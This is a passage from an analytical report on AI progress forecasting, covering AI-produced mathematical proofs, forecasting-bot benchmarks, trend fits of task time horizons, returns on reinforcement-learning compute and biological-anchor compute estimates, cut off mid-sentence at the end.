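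The width of the human range also depends on which people are included, because much of the distance between a beginner and a champion comes from practice. AI Impacts puts professional level in chess at a rating of about 2,200. At 43 points a year, a program would go from there to the best human rating in 16 years, compared with 49 years from beginner level. In image recognition, AI Impacts found that AI took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

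### Mathematics from arithmetic to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a better test, because today's systems learned it from human text before they practised it for reward. Patel recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024. In 2025 AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 it began to solve open problems posed by Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had tried hard to solve or that had solutions similar to ones already in the literature.

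*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates AI's first solution of a somewhat famous problem to May, when OpenAI's model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. The Navier–Stokes problem was solved in September, 706 further results came out together in October, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on 20 November.

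The unit distance result came about ten months after the Olympiad gold, Navier–Stokes less than four months after that, and the Riemann hypothesis ten weeks later. Many people had expected a longer wait. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year.

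AI did not slow down in calendar time as it moved from problems with published solutions to problems without any, which rules out a hard cap in mathematics. Each discovery may still have cost more, because companies were also spending far more on each attempt.

What we know about the four best-known results gives some idea of what imitation and rewarded search each contributed.

**Navier–Stokes.** OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had settled a question open for roughly 90 years. The company published a written proof and a version in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the work of 10,000 agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) adds that staff carried key ideas from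 one team of agents to another.

OpenAI had also turned its resources to the problem after hearing that other mathematicians were exploring similar research, though it said it had seen none of their work. Those mathematicians were Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that they were building on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's model was probably trained on papers from that programme too. Most likely, human work suggested where to look, and the model found the proof through an enormous search that people helped to steer.

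The **Unique Games Conjecture** implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of it on 6 October, again with a Lean version. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction. If she is right, the model did more than combine pieces of existing papers.

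The logic problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, but in October AI found one that does not. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. OpenAI had its own refutation, with a Lean proof. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. We would expect a long search with a reliable check to produce an idea like this, which was hard to find but easy to simplify afterwards.

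The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude proved it between 6 October and 16 November. Their argument builds on Stepanov's method, which had settled a related statement about curves over finite number systems. That method uses polynomials that equal zero "several times over" at the same point, which has no obvious meaning for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the effect with a chain of theta lifts, a technique for carrying highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another.

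The Lean proof has about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Lean's own checker accepted every module, and four independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. Two tools confirmed that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Lean's standard library. A prose draft was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge says he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

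Imitation and search seem to have contributed different parts of the argument. The starting analogy and the many borrowed techniques came from human mathematics, and a model that has read nearly all of it is well placed to connect them. But no human text contained the 819,000 steps, and the model could build such a long argument only because it could use a program to check which steps worked. Anthropic reports that in an earlier attempt, Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but produced a new result about the same function by extending mathematicians' existing ideas.

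The timing also suggests that RL made a large difference. The Straits Times dates the companies' use of RL to about two years before September 2026, which is roughly when models stopped struggling with school competitions. Other changes, such as larger models and longer thinking at the time of use, may also have contributed, and the timing alone can't distinguish their effects from those of RL. Still, in 2023, models trained mostly by imitation couldn't do the arithmetic, even though their training data already included the textbooks.

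People were not far behind AI on some of these problems. Williams reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster eventually announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. He also reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written, without AI, a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians are still working through. If the draft holds up, AI and a person proved the hypothesis at about the same time, though AI took six weeks.

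### Choosing what to prove

People posed all four of these problems, and Toby Ord argues that this matters a great deal. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, he points out that machines took over numerical calculation and then much of algebra, and that mathematicians moved on to more interesting work each time. He expects the same to happen with proof, because mathematicians would still have good questions to ask and new fields to found.

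Ord argues that there are too many possible mathematical questions to find the important ones by checking them all. More mathematical statements can be written in a single line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by going through them in order, and judging each question quickly wouldn't help either. Mathematicians somehow find important questions without considering most of the unimportant ones.

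New fields are even rarer. Ord notes that someone could have explained the key ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand. But nobody thought of them for another two thousand years, and a shortage of proofs was not the reason.

There is no good benchmark for asking questions, so there is no verifiable reward to train on. Ord concludes that models would have this skill only if it were a by-product of pretraining or of learning to prove things. In August 2026 he said that AI might still acquire it very quickly.

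Patel concedes that AI has progressed more in the parts of mathematics where checking is easy, such as finding counterexamples, than in building theories. The Riemann proof, which appeared a week after Patel's essay, strengthens his reply that AI can solve such problems without the skills Ord has in mind. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because solving it should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Claude apparently found such a connection, although it was working on a 167-year-old question.

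Choosing research problems is therefore the clearest case where AI still seems to trail people. METR also found that AI still needed people's help with the most important parts of Anthropic's model training. Neither case has a score that shows how large the gap is or how fast it is closing. More generally, researchers can measure progress best in fields where answers are easy to grade. RL also works best in those fields, so the published record probably makes AI progress look more consistently fast across fields than it is.

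### Forecasting, where the world gives the score

The reward for forecasting world events is real but noisy and slow. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance learns little from one outcome and may wait months for it. If good rewards explain AI's fast progress in mathematics, its progress in forecasting should be slower.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team made from the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

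100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened ÷ probability the professionals gave to it)

Zero means that the teams did equally well. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores so far:

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
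| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap fell from 20 points to almost nothing, but not steadily. Metaculus found no clear trend in the first four seasons and said the bots' true level might have been about −15 throughout. After a break in the comparison, the gap nearly closed. The 95% confidence interval for spring 2026 ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the small change since then could easily be chance. The best individual forecasters are still human. In summer, four of the ten professionals outscored every bot.

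AI has also placed near the top of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's own bots finished 37th, 23rd and 33rd over three seasons, with no clear improvement. More specialised systems did much better. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) found that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, and AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI went on to take the top two places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

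Much of this improvement may come from how developers use the models. The bot that won Metaculus's spring tournament ran several research processes in parallel and averaged repeated forecasts. These methods would make AI better at forecasting even if no model had learned a skill its human sources lacked.

If the bots now stay level with the professionals, one explanation would be the human-data cap. Another is that the professionals may already forecast nearly as well as the available information allows. Averaging the two teams' forecasts would help distinguish these explanations. If the average clearly beat both teams, each must have been missing something, and the stall would reflect a limit of the bots.

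A clear and lasting lead for the bots would be more informative, because it would show that AI can surpass the best people even where feedback is noisy and takes months. That would weaken, but not remove, the case for expecting a long gap between superhuman mathematics and superhuman skill in other areas. A tournament has hundreds of scored questions in a season, whereas a company makes few large decisions and never learns how the alternatives would have turned out.

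### Scores that hide an overtaking

Even if AI systems were better forecasters than the best humans, the lead could be hard to detect. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it used statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer models.

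Some of the questions also come with a market price, which reflects the judgement of many human traders. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A program that copied the price would look like an excellent forecaster. The paper also found that the superforecasters' published index fell 4.7 points in four months only because the benchmark's scale had moved; their underlying score had not changed.

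Profits are harder to earn by copying, since a trader who agrees with the market price has no reason to bet. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes such accounts. They are some evidence of forecasting skill, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results.

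A different problem is that tests with a maximum score can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit every year, and its chance of answering a typical question correctly follows the usual S-shaped curve. Its scores over seven years might be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain falls from 23 points to 3, although ability is still growing at the same rate. Test designers often aim their questions at skilled people, so this false slowdown tends to appear near human level, which is also where a human-data cap would cause a real one.

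Errors in answer keys written by people can lower the ceiling further. If 5% of the labels in an image test are wrong, a perfect system scores 95%, and a system that has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes may score higher.

### One record, two curves

METR avoids a fixed maximum by measuring the length of tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025 METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's data on 15 leading models to show that a curve which levels off fits too:

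horizon = γ × eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ), where x rises steadily with the release date

When x is well below zero, this is almost the same as γeˣ, an ordinary exponential, so early data can't show where the ceiling γ lies, or whether there is one. The inflection point is at x = 0, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. Ge and colleagues put that point at 6 June 2025, while METR had placed it far in the future.

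The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but this comparison favours the S-curve more than it should. METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, which treats a doubling from 2 to 4 minutes like one from 80 to 160. Squared error in the horizon itself gives most of the weight to the newest models, because their horizons are the longest. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 20 minutes adds 100 times as much error as predicting 4 minutes instead of 2. The S-curve also has an extra parameter to adjust.

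The simple version now looks wrong. An S-curve of this form levels off at exactly twice its value at the inflection point, so horizons should never have exceeded double their June 2025 level. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That estimate uses a different scale, but it is hard to reconcile with a plateau that close.

Ge and colleagues also propose a version closer to the question of imitation and experience. They multiply two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning that developers add through further training. The base curve bends in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. They prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced bends can keep looking roughly exponential until the last curve bends, and then levels off. On this account, RL took over as pretraining gains faded, and the trend will continue only if something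 else, perhaps automated research, takes over from RL.

They accept that data alone cannot rule out either a coming plateau or continued exponential growth, which they call plausible. The mathematics results of autumn 2026 don't settle the matter either, partly because they reflect a different skill and partly because an S-curve rises fastest, in absolute terms, at its inflection point. The largest gains yet could therefore come on an exponential or in the middle of an S-curve. The difference would show first in the doubling time, which stays constant on an exponential but lengthens on an S-curve well before the gains begin to shrink.

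## How much ability reinforcement learning buys with more compute

If RL has replaced pretraining as the main source of progress, forecasters need to know how much more it can improve models. Additional compute might yield less and less ability. RL might also only make models reliable at things they could already do occasionally, in which case it would eventually run out of abilities to improve.

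### One bit for 10,000 tokens

During pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. Toby Ord estimates in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that each token supplies about 3 bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A text of 10,000 tokens therefore supplies about 30,000 bits. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write 10,000 tokens and find out only whether the whole attempt passed. If it passes with probability p, the result carries on average

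H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

In reinforcement learning, the pass-or-fail result of an attempt gives at most 1 bit of information on average, when the chance of passing is one half. Over an attempt of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than pretraining. If only 1% of attempts pass, the average falls to 0.08 bits per attempt, or about 370,000 times less per token than pretraining.

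Attempts can also be much longer. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that they often run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that writing a token takes much more computing time than reading one. Ord estimates that the information gained per hour of training falls by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000 overall.

Bits are a poor measure of usefulness, though. Many of the 30,000 bits in a text record details such as which of two synonyms the writer preferred. The one bit from a reward records whether the answer was right, which is what the developer cares about. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, far outperformed its likely predecessor in mathematics and science, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that this did not take much more training compute.

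### Ord's estimate of the returns

In October 2025, Ord tried to measure the returns directly from OpenAI's published charts of o1's scores on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. One chart showed the score rising with RL compute, and the other with inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart for o3 fitted this pattern, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

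Matching the gain from m times as much inference compute takes about m² times as much RL compute. To compare RL with pretraining, Ord used two outside estimates that 100 times as much training, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, is worth 1,000 times as much inference. Matching that step through RL alone would take 1,000², or one million, times as much RL compute.

RL had still been a bargain, because companies started from almost nothing. The table shows how the bargain ends.

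| RL compute as a multiple of pretraining compute | Total training compute | Effect of the next tenfold rise in RL on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.09 times as much |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 times as much |
| 1 | 2 | 5.5 times as much |
| 10 | 11 | 9.2 times as much |

Ord thought that by July 2025 xAI had used as much compute on RL as on pretraining for Grok 4, and that other companies were not far behind. He also argued that RL helps mostly by letting models use longer reasoning well, which raises the cost of every answer.

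The million-fold figure is the weakest part of the analysis, because it squares an uncertain conversion between training and inference compute. If 100 times as much training were worth only 300 times as much inference, the figure would be 90,000. One commenter argued that low information per attempt can't by itself explain a shallow slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute, the curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic scale but keep its shape. The slope gets shallower only if RL becomes less efficient as it goes on, which can happen when attempts get longer. The commenter guessed that RL would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much compute to match a GPT generation.

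Another commenter objected that a model without RL could not catch up just by thinking for longer, since RL raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping. Ord agreed that RL makes the longer thinking possible. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replied that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast and that there is little data on RL scaling.

RL can help by making a model's reasoning more efficient as well as longer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes RL training that penalised the model for thinking time. On some tests the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by thinking longer again.

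### Straight lines and ceilings

Larger experiments have since replaced charts without numbers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)ᴮ)

Here R is the share of problems solved after RL compute C, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that delivers half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a training run correctly predicted the next 50,000.

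The ceiling depended on the method, so the ceiling in one run is not a limit on RL in general. Computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Model size also mattered. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, notes that the larger of the study's two models matched the smaller one's performance using a sixth of the RL compute.

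Companies tend to report that scores rise in a straight line, with each tenfold increase in compute adding the same amount. Meta found this pattern in Muse Spark's training, and Microsoft AI (2026) designed its RL system for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the middle of an S-curve looks almost the same as a straight line. They fitted both curves to two RL runs and then nearly doubled the compute. The run that used only mathematics problems stayed close to the straight line, while the run that also used programming problems levelled off.

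Pretraining affects both a model's ability before RL and the slope of its improvement during RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human chess games and then applied RL on chess puzzles. Models that predicted human moves better scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more games also improved faster. As the total compute budget grew, the best share to use for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. The link between pretraining and RL was similar in a larger language model trained on mathematical text. Ord's slope, measured on particular OpenAI models, may therefore not hold for models with better pretraining.

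None of this guarantees predictable returns in a new field. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) predicted the results of training runs in two video games that used up to 100 times more compute than the runs they had fitted. They had to rank the agents against one another because the games' own scores did not rise smoothly enough. They doubt that scaling laws exist for every environment.

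### Two forecasts from 2025

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, made an argument similar to Ord's, but about growth rates. OpenAI had used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, which came four months earlier. If that pace continued, RL compute would catch up with the total compute used in the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and could then grow only as fast as that total, about fourfold a year. Progress in reasoning might slow as a result.

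Progress could slow sharply if compute growth falls from ten times every four months, or 1,000 times a year, to 4 times a year. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to a score, the yearly gain would fall to about a fifth. Epoch AI warned that good problems might run out too, but said better data and algorithms might keep progress fast after compute growth slowed.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt looked at what the first large increases in RL had delivered. He reported that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. There had been no very large jump, and a single improvement with o3 could explain most of the speedup. Greenblatt had thought 8-hour horizons were plausible by then. He lowered his probability that AI would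 fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and expected fairly steady progress for a year or two.

Some people replied that companies had trained on poor practice environments and that better ones would produce the jump. Greenblatt answered in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that such improvements were already part of the trend, since a steady trend consists of many advances that each feel exceptional to the people who make them. A company could spend $1 billion on a million environments at $1,000 each, which he expected to sustain progress for a while without speeding it up much.

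By 2026, the later stages of training used about as much compute as pretraining, about as Epoch AI had expected. The expected slowdown has not followed. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed. AI also began to prove famous conjectures.

Greenblatt was right about 2025, but progress at Anthropic then sped up more than he expected. Ord's slope could still be right, because companies improved their algorithms and pretrained larger models at the same time. But the speedup shows that a poor return on RL compute is not enough to predict slow progress overall.

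### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers use a metric called pass@k to test whether RL gives a model new abilities. They let the model try each problem k times and count the problems it solves at least once. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem on 1% of tries will usually fail on a single try (pass@1), but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries.

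Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one, and RL changes the model like this:

| | Success per try, easy | Success per try, hard | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The model now does much better on a single try but can no longer solve the hard problem at all. Yang Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025, which Qu (2026) recounts in *Primitives and Paths*. Their RL-trained models did much better on a single try (pass@1), but the same models before RL often caught up when given enough tries. On this view, RL makes a model more likely to do what it could already do sometimes.

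*What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same crossover in a 14-billion-parameter model. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, and the paper concludes that RL does not expand what a model can do. The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so if the test had 30 problems, the whole drop was one problem.

A high pass@k score can reflect lucky guesses, since a model with a thousand tries can guess an answer that is a small whole number. A thousand tries are also too few to tell an absent ability from one that shows up once in a million tries.

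Later studies found that RL can widen a model's range as well as narrow it. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues usually saw pass@1 rise and pass@1024 fall. But on a planning task that the original model rarely solved, pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. They also found that about 13% of the RL model's answers followed a route that was missing from 16 answers by the original model to the same question. This is limited evidence of new methods, because a route that the original model takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

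In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that the model had never solved in 256 tries became solvable during RL, but a larger number stopped being solved as training continued, so the total fell despite real gains. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied RL to a model with a trillion parameters, pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, RL on hard puzzles raised the probability of some correct moves that had been very unlikely, but also of wrong moves that the model already preferred.

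Qu argues that what RL achieves depends on what the model can do before RL starts. If the model sometimes produces a full solution, RL makes that solution common, but if it can do every step and never puts them together, RL has nothing to reward. In Qu's tests on small models, some that had mastered every step still failed to learn the combination. After a modest number of worked examples of it, RL produced large gains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that a little help from a teacher on problems at the edge of the model's ability raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RL.

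The distinction between reliability and ability also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 1,000-step task without a mistake about once in 23,000 tries. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. If RL produced that improvement, it would look like a slight gain in reliability on tests of single steps, but like a new ability to someone who needed the whole task done.

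### From checkable tasks to the rest

Most valuable work can't be checked automatically, so a forecast of TED-AI depends heavily on whether skills learned through RL carry over to it. The public evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained two models from different families, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics and programming, one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not produce general gains.

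Their explanation is that RL changes which strategies a model prefers. The model improves at a new task that rewards the same strategies, and gets worse at one that needs a strategy training has suppressed, even though it has lost no knowledge. For example, a habit of checking every case might help with both algebra and tax law but make a model worse at writing a short letter.

These models were small and trained on one or two subjects, so a company that trains on thousands of kinds of task may get broader transfer. Meta reports that Muse Spark improved smoothly on problems it had not seen in training, but that alone doesn't show that the gains transfer to tasks without a clear answer. AI's recent success in forecasting world events is more encouraging, although much of that success may come from the way developers combine several forecasts.

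### Consequences for dates and abruptness

How much RL improves with more compute matters most for forecast dates if pretraining can add little more. The table shows how long RL alone would take to match the gain from one GPT generation if compute grows fourfold or tenfold a year. The fourfold rate is Epoch AI's figure for training compute, and the tenfold rate is Genewein and colleagues' estimate for compute adjusted for better algorithms.

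| RL compute needed | At 4 times a year | At 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 times (Ord) | 10 years | 6 years |
| 10,000 times (commenter, upper figure) | 6.6 years | 4 years |
| 1,000 times (commenter, lower figure) | 5 years | 3 years |

On any of these figures, compute alone would lead to a gradual takeoff, because exponential growth in spending would produce roughly equal gains in ability at each step. A forecast of abrupt progress therefore has to rely on better methods. The study by Khatri and colleagues shows why such progress is possible. A small change in numerical precision raised the ceiling by 9 percentage points, and automated researchers could search for many such changes.

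If RL only makes existing abilities reliable, it can't take a model beyond what the pretrained version can already do occasionally. Forecast dates would then depend on pretraining and the supply of text, which would support the human-data cap. If RL can also create abilities, the experience view becomes more likely and the dates move earlier. The studies suggest that RL can create abilities if the model sometimes succeeds or gets some help at the start.

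The better the transfer, the sooner TED-AI would follow a Superhuman AI Researcher and the more abrupt the takeoff would be.

Individual skills may still appear suddenly, because RL needs occasional successes to build on, and a slightly better pretrained model can make a task learnable by producing them. Different tasks will usually become learnable at different times, which keeps overall progress smooth. A jump in general ability would require many tasks to become learnable at once, perhaps because they all depended on the same missing skill.

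## Compute estimates from a human lifetime and from evolution

The returns on RL compute measured so far apply to present methods. To estimate how much compute a different way of learning from experience might need, forecasters often turn to biology. A person learns nearly everything they know within one lifetime, but with a brain that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. Cotra (2020) wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI safety. The report estimates how much computation each process involved in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on a computer. It forecasts "transformative AI", which Cotra pictured as raising world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

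### One human lifetime

An infant takes roughly a billion seconds, or 32 years, to become an adult at peak productivity. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP every second, then

lifetime computation ≈ 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The brain's computing speed is the uncertain part of the estimate. Cotra drew on a 2020 review by Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce one signal's effect, the brain does between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and he saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

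Over a billion seconds, estimates based on counting synapses come to between 10²² and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Byrnes guesses that a human-level system would need a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is near the bottom of that range.

Cotra did not expect the methods of 2020 to learn as efficiently as a child. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. So she put the median requirement under this hypothesis at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the biological figure, with a long tail of higher values.

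She then ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million to train, and if a few times more compute could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have paid for it already. This second adjustment removed about 30% of the distribution and moved its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

This second argument is good evidence against the idea that known methods needed only a little more compute. It is much weaker evidence against Byrnes's claim, because no company could have paid to train an algorithm that nobody had written.

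### All the brains in evolution

The other estimate covers every nervous system from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. That took about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For most of it our ancestors were tiny, so Cotra used nematodes, a group of small worms, as a model for them. She assumed that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time and that each did 10⁴ FLOP per second:

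10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10²⁵ FLOP per second

10²⁵ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Today's seven or eight billion people would contribute nearly as much per second as the nematodes, but large human populations are very recent. Estimates of the number of nematodes range from 10²⁰ to 10²², and this uncertainty alone can move the total from 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴². Cotra's full distribution is far wider, with a standard deviation of about five powers of ten and a long tail of lower values.

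*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) ridicules the use of nematodes in the evolution estimate. It argues that how much they compute has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that including them should make readers distrust the rest of the Bio Anchors report. This is a little unfair, since the nematodes stand in for real ancestors. But nearly all of those ancestors' computation went into moving, feeding and mating, so it is a poor measure of how much search it takes to find intelligence.

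In other respects, 10⁴¹ FLOP may be too low, because it leaves out the animals' surroundings. Simulating the soil around a worm could easily take more than the 10,000 FLOP per second allowed for its nervous system. Cotra knew of other omissions, such as the chemistry inside very simple animals. She thought researchers could search more efficiently than evolution did, but she kept the median at 10⁴¹ partly to make up for those omissions.

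### The weight on each anchor

Cotra put only 15% of her probability on these two hypotheses together. Most of the rest went to estimates that start from the size of the brain and the way neural networks learn:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The middle term, the "horizon length", is how much experience the system needs before it can tell whether it did well. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for learning to run a company. Suppose a model does 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (adjustable numbers) and needs about one example per parameter. If every example lasts a year, training takes about 10³⁸ FLOP.

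| Hypothesis | Weight | Median requirement with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 20% | 10³¹ |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 3 × 10³³ |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to decades | 15% | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ |
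| More than any of these | 10% | Not estimated |

Cotra derived dates by projecting how fast spending would grow and how fast chips and algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Against the training runs of 2026

The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Companies rarely publish such figures, and newer models may well have used more, so 10²⁷ is a reasonable round number for late 2026. That equals a thousand lifetimes of human brain activity. GPT-4, released in 2023, had already used about 20 lifetimes' worth.

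A shortage of computing power would hardly delay a method that learned as efficiently as a brain. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete around 70 runs of GPT-4's size in 90 to 100 days. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would take under two hours, and even the highest estimate from counting synapses would take about two weeks.

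Supplying the experience could take longer than supplying the compute. To fit a billion seconds of learning into two weeks, a system has to take in experience about 800 times faster than a person does. This is possible with books, computer code or a simulated world, but not with real objects.

The evolution figure leads to the opposite conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. From 10²⁷ FLOP, reaching 10⁴¹ at that pace would take

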